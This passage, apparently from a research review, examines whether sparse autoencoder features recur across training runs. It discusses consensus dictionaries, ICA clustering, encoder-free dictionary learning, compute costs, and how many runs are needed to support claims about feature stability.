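Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features of different runs concentrate in the same subspace. They took the r strongest directions among one run's unstable features and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable features these directions captured. The share was close to what the other run's own r strongest directions captured.

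This agreement is not very informative when r is large, since a random subspace of 451 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length. About 10% of the 16,384 features, or roughly 1,600, are unstable, which is more than enough vectors to span all 768 dimensions. If the vectors from each of two runs span the whole space, the runs agree automatically, as in the example with three axes.

Chance does not explain the whole result, however. The unstable features are unevenly spread, so their own strongest directions capture more than the r/d expected by chance. Directions from another run capture almost as much, so they must also exceed chance. A stricter baseline would be the strongest directions among another run's *stable* features. If those captured the unstable features equally well, the shared subspace might just reflect directions that are prominent in all GPT-2 activations.

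A second test suggests that the unstable features do occupy their own region of decoder space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors. Its F1 score was about 0.7, depending on the cutoff for "unstable", and hardly changed when they applied the classifier to a different run. Labelling every feature unstable would give an F1 score of only about 0.2.

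### A synthetic dictionary with 20 features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability. They built a dictionary of 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. They then created artificial activations, each the sum of eight features, and trained TopK autoencoders on them from several seeds.

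The autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and the learned versions matched the true features poorly. But they were reproducible as a group, because their subspaces in different runs were clearly more similar than a random baseline. A random plane in 32 dimensions would capture on average only 2/32, or 6%, of a vector's squared length.

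Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain a reappearance probability of 0.25 at a cosine similarity threshold of about 0.7. A direction in the plane matches anything within 45 degrees on either side at that threshold, which is a quarter of the circle. If another run learned 20 random directions in the plane, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. The much lower observed probability suggests that the learned features also pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they included parts of ordinary features.

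The true features in the plane could also be partly recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which only one unstable feature fired, subtracted the contributions of the stable features and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original decoder vectors were. The researchers present the method only as a diagnostic, because it requires the number of features as an input and retraining the encoder around the corrected vectors did not improve reconstruction.

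The synthetic model shows that a shared subspace can make features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real network.

### Crowded features recur more often

Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours recur more often. They had expected these features to recur less, because sharing a small region with many others could make a feature unstable. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In pairs of one stable and one unstable feature from a Pythia-70M autoencoder, the stable feature was more crowded about 82% of the time.

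A crowded feature might have more chances to match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features fired. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature and its second-best match. The correlation between matched features was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. The stable features therefore corresponded individually.

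This is evidence against treating crowding as a sign of instability, but it doesn't rule out that the unstable features share a subspace. The three features on the circle are 120 degrees apart, so they aren't crowded, yet they can still rotate freely. The roughly 450 dimensions that unstable features mostly occupy leave plenty of room for isolated features to do the same.

A group can also fail to recur. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared groups of features between three runs on Boltz-1, a protein structure prediction model. The score was the average squared cosine of the angles between the two groups' subspaces. Its chance level is the group's number of dimensions divided by 384. Features for the 20 amino acids scored 0.85 when the researchers matched them by decoder vector, but only 0.36 when they matched them by when they fired. Features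 for some more complex protein motifs, also matched by firing, scored 0.13. A low group score is therefore hard to interpret, because changing the matching method shifted the amino acid score by 0.49, while the amino acids and motifs differed by only 0.23 when both were matched by firing.

Peng and colleagues prove that if the true features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with as few active features, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. On this view, the individual features are real, and runs disagree instead because of imperfect training, too little data or a poor choice of sparsity. But the theorem also assumes that no feature direction in a small set is a weighted sum of the others. Three directions in a plane always violate this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the synthetic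 plane or the circle. Which view is right may differ from one concept to another.

### Keeping the group

A consensus method that averages unstable features one by one will produce directions that appear in none of the runs. On the circle, averaging the features at 0 and 60 degrees gives a feature at 30 degrees. With many runs at evenly spaced rotations, the averages approach zero.

The subspace can be averaged instead. For each run, take perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vᵣ that span the group, and form the projection matrix

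P = Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ

The matrix P is the same whichever perpendicular vectors we choose within the subspace. We then average P over the runs and find the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvalue is the share of its eigenvector's squared length that lies in a run's subspace, averaged over the runs. A value near 1 means that nearly every run contains that direction, while unrelated subspaces would give values around r/d. In the opening example, P is identical for runs A and B, so all three shared directions have an eigenvalue of 1.

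Finding a group that recurs helps only if the group is small. One group of 1,600 unstable features spread over hundreds of dimensions would give an analyst little to interpret. Smaller groups are difficult to find because their members may not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine features that they already knew belonged to three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to separate the concepts. They got good results from measuring how often one feature fired when another did, and from an Ising model, which estimates whether two features fire together more or less often than their individual rates and their links to other features would predict. Features that cover different parts of a curve may rarely fire together, so a strong negative link can also indicate that they belong to the same group.

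The test covered only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround. Theory also gives a reason to prefer learning the groups directly. For one class of ICA models, Lahat proved in *Second order multidimensional independent component analysis* that fitting single components first and clustering them afterwards gives a larger error than the best method that models the groups from the start.

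In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to neural networks. Their "block-sparse featurizers" switch whole blocks of directions on or off and allow positive and negative codes within each block. Rotating a block's directions and codes together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so they treat the subspace as the component. To describe what a block represents, they apply PCA to its contributions over the data rather than interpreting the arbitrary directions found in training.

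On artificial data made by adding points from known curves and surfaces, these blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the individual shapes, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16. Blocks that small can be interpreted as units, but these results don't establish that the same blocks recur across seeds. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language models less well than image models.

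## Has a consensus dictionary been built from neural network representations?

Gerasimov and colleagues built a consensus dictionary in 2026 by pooling the features of many sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka had already applied Icasso to word embeddings in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024).

### Icasso on word embeddings

Li and colleagues used English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings from FastText, which learns a 300-dimensional vector for each word from large amounts of text. For each language, they ran ICA ten times on the embeddings of 50,000 words, with 300 components per run, and grouped the 3,000 resulting estimates into 300 clusters.

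The Iq scores fell sharply below 0.8. Only 118 clusters for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese scored above that level, so at least 60% of the components in each language were not very stable. Many of the stable ones were easy to interpret from the words with the highest codes. One English component had the top words "boat", "sail" and "buoy", and another had "nun", "pope" and "monk".

Li and colleagues wanted to find out whether different languages share components. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, had matched components across languages by correlation without first checking which ones recur within a language. Li and colleagues took the centres of the 118 highest-scoring clusters in each language and compared them using Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test, which was designed for brain scans from different people. Only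 64 Japanese clusters had scored above 0.8, the level Li and colleagues treated as consistent, so the comparison included 54 Japanese components below that level.

The test found 47 groups of matching components, containing 120 of the 354 (34%). Of these groups, 26 included all three languages. The test shows that the matches are unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the components have the same meaning, because a correlation of about 0.15 was enough to start a group.

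Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched components were similar. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the judges agreed with one another, was 0.36, but the paper reports this as fair agreement between the components and human judgement. The expected chance agreement of 0.531 implies that the judges gave one answer about 62% of the time and the other 38%, but it does not show which answer was "similar".

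### From word embeddings to activations

Word embeddings are an easier case than a language model's activations because each word has one fixed vector, whereas an activation also depends on the preceding text. When Li and colleagues tried ICA on contextual embeddings from BERT, an early language model, it didn't converge. They attributed this to a shortage of data.

More data may not have been enough to make ICA converge. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran FastICA on each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. FastICA converged on seven layers with 100,000 activations per layer, but on only two with a million. Ten layers passed after Liu and Han scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a run once 95% of its components had settled.

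Checking that a component has settled within one run does not test its stability, because the component may still be absent from the next run. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) tested stability by running ICA on the differences between embeddings of sentences and their translations, with eight random starts for each combination of embedding model and language. It reports that the runs found largely the same structure, but it used the reruns to check its results rather than to assemble a consensus dictionary.

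ICA also can't return more components than the activations have dimensions. That limits it to 768 components for GPT-2 Small, while each of Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders has 16,384 features.

### Pooling the features of many autoencoders

Gerasimov and colleagues built their dictionary from the autoencoders they had trained to measure reappearance probability. They went through the runs in a fixed order, one feature at a time, and added a feature's decoder vector only if its cosine similarity to every vector already in the dictionary was below 0.7. This leaves one copy of each feature that recurs, along with the features that only a few runs found.

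They then calculated how often each pooled feature reappeared in the source runs and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, so the new dictionary was the same size as the originals. Finally, they tuned the new autoencoder on about 2 million tokens, 0.2% of the billion used in each source run.

For comparison, they built one dictionary from the features with the lowest probabilities and another from randomly chosen features. After tuning, the high-probability dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. The low-probability dictionary did worse than an autoencoder that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens.

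The result for the random selection is less clear. According to the main text, it fell between the other two, but according to an appendix, it essentially matched the ordinary autoencoder. The difference matters because a random selection from a large pool should contain mostly unstable features. A feature that every run finds enters the pool only once, while each new run adds more features that rarely recur. If a random selection reconstructs activations as well as the stable one, good reconstruction after tuning is little evidence for the value of choosing stable features.

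Either way, selecting stable features appeared to do little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make single runs more stable by weighting errors more heavily in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance, a trade-off that pooling avoided.

They then compared the pooled dictionary with an ordinary one on four tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks. Higher scores are better on all four.

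| Test | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts, for example by topic. An improvement in the explanation score is unsurprising because stable features had better explanations in the original runs.

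The other two tests remove 20 features from the model's activations. In one, the removal should stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. In the other, it should disrupt the classifier for one category without affecting those for other categories. The pooled dictionary did slightly worse on both.

Gerasimov and colleagues report one score per dictionary with no margin of error, so some of these differences may be noise. Targeted probe perturbation is also sensitive to the benchmark's settings, according to an audit cited by Liu and Han. The scores support the claim that pooling does no serious harm, but they are weak evidence that it helps.

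### Tuning brings back some instability

In the example that Gerasimov and colleagues plot, all the selected features had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, but some fell below that level afterward.

Many of the "most probable features" used as the starting point were not themselves stable. Only about half of the features in an ordinary run, roughly 8,500, count as stable. These are largely the same in each run, so pooling more runs adds few new ones. To fill 16,384 places, the selection has to include features that recur much less often.

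Gerasimov and colleagues take the shift during tuning as evidence that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. The circle of data described earlier shows how this could happen. All six features from the two runs enter the pool because none of them match. If the features from other runs lie at different angles, each of the six has a low reappearance probability, and the ranking may discard them all. The new dictionary would then reconstruct that part of the data poorly, and tuning would move other features to cover it, in directions as arbitrary as those from any single run.

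A simpler possibility is that tuning, which is a short additional training run with the usual objective, may pull the dictionary towards the nearest local minimum. Training only the encoder, with the decoder vectors held fixed, would prevent this drift and show how much reconstruction depends on it.

### How the method differs from Icasso and consensus NMF

All three methods look for components that recur, but they make different choices at almost every step:

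| | Icasso | Consensus NMF | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Unmixing vectors, by their source signals | Programs | Decoder vectors |
| How it groups copies | Average linkage | Outlier filter, then k-means | Drops any vector with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already kept |
| How it judges recurrence | Iq | Distance to near neighbours from about 30% of runs | Reappearance probability |
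| What represents a group | Centrotype | Median | First vector found |
| Where the codes come from | The unmixing vectors | An exact refit | A tuned encoder |

Of the three ways to choose a representative, the pooled dictionary's is the least principled. It keeps the first vector found, which may lie at the edge of the group, whereas a centrotype or a median reflects the whole group. The order in which vectors are found can also change the number of features. For example, three vectors could lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.77, and the two outer vectors have a similarity of 0.17. If the vector at 0 degrees comes first, the pool keeps it, drops the one at 40 and keeps the one at 80. If the vector at 40 degrees, which is the centrotype, comes first, the pool keeps only that one.

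The similarity threshold of 0.7 makes this a practical concern. Consensus NMF can use a median because its filter usually leaves copies with similarities above 0.99. At 0.7, a group can contain features with different meanings. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square". Adding "blue square" to the pool first excludes both simpler features, while adding either of them first excludes "blue square".

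A simple improvement would be to calculate reappearance probabilities before removing duplicates, then go through the features from most to least probable. Each representative would then be the feature in its neighbourhood that the most runs reproduce. Ties would still be common among highly stable features, so breaking them might require a centrotype.

Ranking by reappearance probability also favours features that fire often. The Supreme Court citation feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs would probably not be selected, despite its clear meaning. Consensus NMF has the same weakness with rare cell types. Because the pooled dictionary has a fixed size, whether a feature is included depends partly on how many others rank above it.

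### Would a second pool give the same dictionary?

The most direct test of a consensus dictionary is to build it twice from separate sets of runs and count the features the two versions share. With 96 runs, one could pool the first 48 and the last 48 separately, then tune both results before comparing them. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They measure how often the pooled features appear in individual runs, which doesn't show whether another set of runs would produce the same selection of features.

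The two pools would need to be independent. Two dictionaries tuned from the same pool could agree just because 2 million tokens had not moved them far. Brzozowski and Chung found this problem in archetypal autoencoders, which build each decoder vector as a weighted average of cluster centres in the data. When two runs started from the same centres, their dictionaries began identical and stayed almost identical throughout training. With separate random starts, the average distance between nearest decoder vectors (1 minus cosine similarity) was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders.

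Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. For pooled dictionaries, the distance before tuning would show whether the selection is reproducible, and any later change would show what tuning adds or removes. The source runs should also use different data orders, unlike those of Gerasimov and colleagues.

The closest existing test is in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025). Its simplest method differs from a consensus dictionary because it joins the dictionaries of several autoencoders end to end, keeping duplicates, and averages their reconstructions. The paper tested five such ensembles of eight autoencoders each, trained from different starting weights. On Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity between a feature and its best match in the other ensembles was 0.63, compared with 0.27 for single autoencoders with as many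 features as an ensemble.

A feature easily counts as recurring under this measure, because its best match can come from any of the other four ensembles, which together contain 32 autoencoders. If a feature has a 10% chance of a close match in any one autoencoder, its chance of at least one match is 34% among four autoencoders and 97% among 32. An ensemble can therefore score higher than the autoencoders it contains even if no individual feature is more reproducible.

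### Why the encoder has to be learned again

A dictionary is of little use without a way to calculate the codes. Icasso clusters the unmixing vectors, which recover the sources, so it needs no separate step to get the codes. Consensus NMF holds its programs fixed and solves for the codes exactly. A sparse autoencoder calculates them with a trained encoder, and each encoder vector depends on the other features in its dictionary.

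A two-dimensional example shows why. Let the decoder vectors be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (2, 0), which contains only the first feature. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each decoder vector, the codes are 2 and 1.2, so the second feature fires when it should not, and the reconstruction is (2.72, 0.96). The encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give the correct codes, 2 and 0.

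If we replace the second feature with (0.6, −0.8), the correct encoder vector for the first feature changes to (1, 0.75), even though the first feature stays the same. Pooling replaces most of a feature's neighbours, so the feature's old encoder vector may no longer be correct.

With thousands of features in 768 dimensions, an encoder vector can't cancel out every other feature as it does in this example, so training finds a compromise. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicting sparse codes well required a specialized recurrent network, even with a known dictionary and examples of the correct codes. The encoder of a typical sparse autoencoder is much simpler than that network.

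The alternative is to solve for each activation's codes separately, as consensus NMF does for each cell. Non-negativity alone wouldn't make the codes of an overcomplete dictionary sparse, so the problem needs a penalty:

minimize ½‖x − Da − b‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

Here x is the activation, D is the dictionary, b is an offset and a contains the codes. A larger λ makes more of the codes zero. As with consensus NMF's refit, the result doesn't depend on a random start.

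In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi and colleagues measured how much this improves the codes of trained autoencoders. They used artificial data with known features, about 60 active at a time, and kept each autoencoder's learned dictionary fixed. The table shows their results for TopK autoencoders. "Dictionary accuracy" is the average cosine similarity between learned and true features, and "code accuracy" is the average correlation between their codes.

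| Features | Dictionary accuracy | Code accuracy with encoder | Code accuracy after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Solving for the codes helped when the dictionary was nearly right but made no difference when it was wrong. Doing the same for a pooled dictionary could therefore help, but only if pooling has found good features.

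### Training without an encoder

Choi and colleagues suspected that poor codes also make the dictionaries less consistent, because each decoder vector's update depends on the codes. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. At each training step, it solves for the codes under the current dictionary, then holds them fixed while it updates the dictionary.

The penalty makes the codes too small. If an activation is exactly three times a single decoder vector and λ is 1, the best code is 2. ConSDL therefore fits the non-zero codes a second time without the penalty, which brings the code back to 3. ConSDL also discourages features that are active on the same input from pointing in similar directions.

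Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of sparse autoencoder on two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, with three random seeds for each combination. Between ConSDL runs, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their codes had an average correlation of 0.78. ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as the autoencoders'.

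These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages for the six autoencoder types. Compared with the best autoencoder on each measure, the gains shrink to 1.9% for the decoder vectors and 13.3% for the codes, so ConSDL's clearest advantage is in how consistently it assigns codes. However, no single autoencoder type did well on both measures. MP-SAE came close to ConSDL on decoder vectors, but its codes were much less consistent.

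Removing the encoder was not enough by itself, as the results for Pythia-160M with 12,288 features show:

| Version | Decoder similarity between runs | Explained variance | Features that never fire | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving for codes only | 0.29 | 69% | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With second fit | 0.84 | 92% | 0 | 3,191 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.30 | 72% | 8,652 | 239 |
| With both | 0.81 | 93% | 0 | 0 |

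Without the second fit, most of the dictionary went unused. With the second fit alone, the runs agreed slightly more than with the full method, but about a quarter of the features were near-duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, agreement fell for that version but stayed high for the full method.

On artificial data, they also found that methods whose runs agreed more tended to be more accurate. Across methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. This is encouraging for any method based on recurrence, but the true features in these data occurred independently. The mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied arise when features occur together, so there was little chance in this test for runs to agree on that kind of mistake.

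ConSDL learns each dictionary from a single run, so it is not a consensus method. Training ConSDL takes roughly ten times as long as training a TopK autoencoder, so about the same computation could train ten TopK autoencoders to be pooled. Choi and colleagues compare ConSDL only with single autoencoders, and it remains unclear whether ConSDL or pooling would give the more reproducible dictionary.

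The two approaches could also be combined by pooling decoder vectors from many runs, holding them fixed and solving for the codes as ConSDL does. This would be the closest equivalent of consensus NMF for an overcomplete dictionary, and the selected features couldn't drift because the decoder wouldn't be trained further. Neither Gerasimov and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues report trying this.

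## How many runs are needed, and can sparse autoencoders afford them?

With ICA, training repeated runs, comparing their components and clustering them all take little computation. Kairov and colleagues fitted about 100,000 decompositions in roughly 1,500 processor hours. With sparse autoencoders, storage and clustering become impractical first, but both problems have workarounds. Training takes by far the most computation, and it has no comparable shortcut.

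### Why the full similarity matrix doesn't fit

Icasso compares every estimate with every other. Himberg and Hyvärinen's test on a brain recording produced 300 estimates, so the similarity matrix had 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries. The table shows how quickly the matrix grows, assuming four bytes per entry.

| Runs | Components in total | Matrix entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ICA runs of 20 components | 300 | 90,000 | 0.36 megabytes |
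| 96 GPT-2 autoencoders of 16,384 features | 1.57 million | 2.5 trillion | 10 terabytes |
| 100 autoencoders of 131,072 features | 13.1 million | 172 trillion | 690 terabytes |

The middle row describes the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, but that half still takes up 5 terabytes. Standard hierarchical clustering also takes time that grows at least with the square of the number of components.

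Calculating the similarities takes far less computation than training the autoencoders. Each similarity is a dot product of two vectors with 768 entries, which takes about 1,536 operations, so the whole GPT-2 matrix takes about 4 × 10¹⁵. Each autoencoder has about 25 million parameters (2 × 768 × 16,384). A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the updates. With a billion tokens per run, the 96 training runs take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as calculating the similarities.

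The ratio has a simple form. For R runs of F features, each trained on T tokens,

training cost / comparison cost ≈ 6T / (RF)

The number of dimensions cancels out. Comparing the features would take as much compute as training only if the pooled features outnumbered the tokens in each run by six to one. TopK autoencoders need less training compute because they can skip some of the decoder's work, but the saving is not nearly enough to change the conclusion.

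### Working without the full matrix

The simplest workaround is to compare every run with one anchor run, as Gerasimov and colleagues did. Calculating reappearance probabilities requires only each anchor feature's best match in each of the other 95 runs, which comes to 1.56 million numbers, or about 6 megabytes. A program can compare one pair of runs at a time, using about a gigabyte of memory, and keep only the best matches. But the results cover only features that the anchor run learned.

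Matching components one to one between every pair of runs takes much more work. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm on all 36 pairs of their nine runs. With 96 runs there would be 4,560 pairs, and the algorithm's worst-case time grows with the cube of the dictionary size.

We can cluster the features from all the runs while storing only each feature's nearest neighbours. Storing 100 neighbours for each of the 1.57 million GPT-2 features takes about 1.3 gigabytes, at eight bytes per neighbour. The outlier filter in consensus NMF would need fewer, because it uses neighbours from about 30% of the runs, or 29 out of 96. The greedy deduplication behind the pooled dictionary also avoids the full matrix of pairwise comparisons, since it compares each feature only with those already kept.

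Average linkage, Icasso's clustering method, can also work from such a list. In *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time*, Dhulipala, Eisenstat and colleagues (2021) first link each point to its nearest neighbours and then cluster the resulting graph. This made clustering 21 to 77 times faster on their test data. In *TeraHAC*, Dhulipala, Łącki and colleagues (2023) save more time by allowing merges that are slightly out of order. In their main setting, if the most similar pair of clusters has a similarity of 0.88, the algorithm may merge a pair at 0.80 first. Cluster quality differed from exact clustering by 1% to 3%. They used the method to group 31 billion web queries, about 20,000 times the number of features in the GPT-2 pool.

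These algorithms treat any pair missing from the list as having a similarity of zero, so the list should include at least as many neighbours as there are runs. If all 96 runs find the same feature but we keep only 30 neighbours for each copy, at least 37% of the pairs among the copies will be missing, and a tight cluster will look loose.

### The training bill

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models and released publicly. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Training each one took 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so repeating it 15 times would take more than three times as much as GPT-3 did.

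Training a single autoencoder repeatedly is much more manageable. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, a run on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. Fifteen runs would occupy the eight chips for about two weeks, and 96 runs for more than three months. Kairov and colleagues' 100,000 decompositions took 1,500 hours, and the same number of TPU chip hours would be enough for fewer than eight of these runs.

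A well-funded laboratory could therefore afford repeated runs on a layer of particular interest, but probably not on every layer of a large model. Published collections include few reruns. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Its successor, which covers the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does provide extra seeds, but for autoencoders trained on a single layer, it provides them at only four layers of each language model and for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity.

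Reruns can share their training data. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations fill about 110 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, and they had several training jobs read from the same server. Testing new random starts is therefore cheaper than testing new data, since 15 separate samples would need 15 times the storage or a new pass through the language model for each run.

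Gadgil and colleagues varied only the starting weights of their autoencoders, partly because they considered bootstrapping impractical at this scale. But every run of a bootstrap could use the same stored activations, with each activation used a random number of times drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of the activations would then drop out of any given run, as in an ordinary bootstrap. This would take negligible extra storage, so resource limits alone don't explain the lack of tests of statistical reliability.

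### How many runs does a claim need?

If a feature has probability p of reappearing in a new run, the number of reappearances in N other runs follows a binomial distribution. The estimated rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.13 with 15 other runs and 0.05 with 95. A measured rate of 0.5 is therefore consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with 15 other runs, and 0.4 to 0.6 with 95.

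Showing that a feature nearly always reappears takes more runs. If its true rate were only 0.95, it would still reappear in all N runs with probability 0.95ᴺ. This falls below 5% at N = 59, so 59 reappearances without a miss show a rate above 0.95 with 95% confidence. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Claim about the reappearance rate | Reappearances needed without a miss |
|---|---|
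| Above 0.5 | 5 |
| Above 0.8 | 14 |
| Above 0.9 | 29 |
| Above 0.95 | 59 |
| Above 0.99 | 299 |

Himberg and Hyvärinen's test used 15 runs, which provide 14 comparisons with an anchor run. A component that appears in all 14 probably appears in more than 80% of runs, but it may not appear in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 91 of 95 runs. This is a reasonable way to sort features, but exactly 91 reappearances are evidence only that a feature's true reappearance rate is above about 0.90. Claims about individual features are even harder to support when we search a whole dictionary. Among 1,000 features with a true rate of 0.95, about 48 would reappear 59 times in a row by luck. To keep the chance of any such error below 5% across 16,384 features, we would need about 248 reappearances in a row.

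It is also hard to show that a feature rarely or never recurs. A feature that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs was absent from the other eight, but its true rate of recurrence could still be as high as 0.31, at the same level of confidence. If it were absent from 95 other runs, the upper limit would be 0.03.

Other questions need far fewer runs. Two are enough for a rough estimate of the average overlap between dictionaries, because the average covers thousands of features. A few more runs show how much the overlap varies from pair to pair.

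Selecting the better features also takes relatively few runs. Suppose we have four runs and keep a feature from one of them if it reappears in at least two of the other three. A feature with a true reappearance rate of 0.95 passes 99.3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05 passes 0.7% of the time. Features in between are harder to sort, since one with a rate of 0.6 passes 65% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that pooling four autoencoders was enough to fill a new dictionary mostly with features that had high reappearance rates. However, they describe estimating those rates within the same small pool, which makes the selected features seem more reproducible than they are. With three comparisons, a feature whose true rate is 0.6 has a 22% chance of reappearing in all three. Runs not used for selection would give a fairer estimate.

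### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to avoid most of the training by using measurements of one run to predict which features would recur in others. Their main experiment used three TopK autoencoders on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each had 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one other run and those that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens.

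They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on six statistics for each feature. One is neighbour crowding, which is how close a feature lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The table lists all six, with accuracy given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

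| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| How often the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |
| All six | 0.869 | |

The full classifier did much better than the obvious baseline, firing frequency, which added nothing to the other five statistics. The effect on reconstruction error predicted stability well by itself but added almost nothing to the full set, presumably because the other statistics contain much the same information. Even with all six statistics, the classifier ranks the unstable feature higher in about 13% of pairs of one stable and one unstable feature.

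To test whether chance matches in dense regions explained the crowding result, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves the spacing of its features but destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached the matching threshold of 0.7. They labelled the closest pairs as matches anyway, in the same proportion as before, and crowding predicted these labels no better than guessing (0.501).

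Labels based on two comparisons per feature are noisy, since a feature with a true match rate of 0.5 would count as stable a quarter of the time. Lim and colleagues therefore did five training runs of 500 million tokens each and counted a feature as stable only if it had a match in all four other runs. The AUROC for crowding alone rose from 0.812 to 0.857. Some of that rise may reflect clearer cases, because the same borderline feature would now count as stable only 6% of the time.

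### When the predictor works elsewhere

A classifier can save computation only if it also works on runs it wasn't trained on. Lim and colleagues' classifier did almost as well on another run of the same autoencoder, and on larger Pythia models. It scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On Pythia-410M, the scores were 0.819 and 0.831.

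It scored 0.414 on GPT-2, worse than guessing. A feature's effect on reconstruction error varies 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so this statistic dominated the predictions. Rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's own range, which requires no stability labels, raised the score to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's labels.

The amount of training mattered more than the size of the model. A classifier fitted to autoencoders after 50 million training tokens scored only 0.697 on the same autoencoders after a billion. Among the labelled features, 15% were stable at the earlier point and 76% at the later one, so the classifier was fitted to a very different population from the one it was tested on. The method also scored lower (0.708) when 256 features were active at a time, a setting in which few features were stable.

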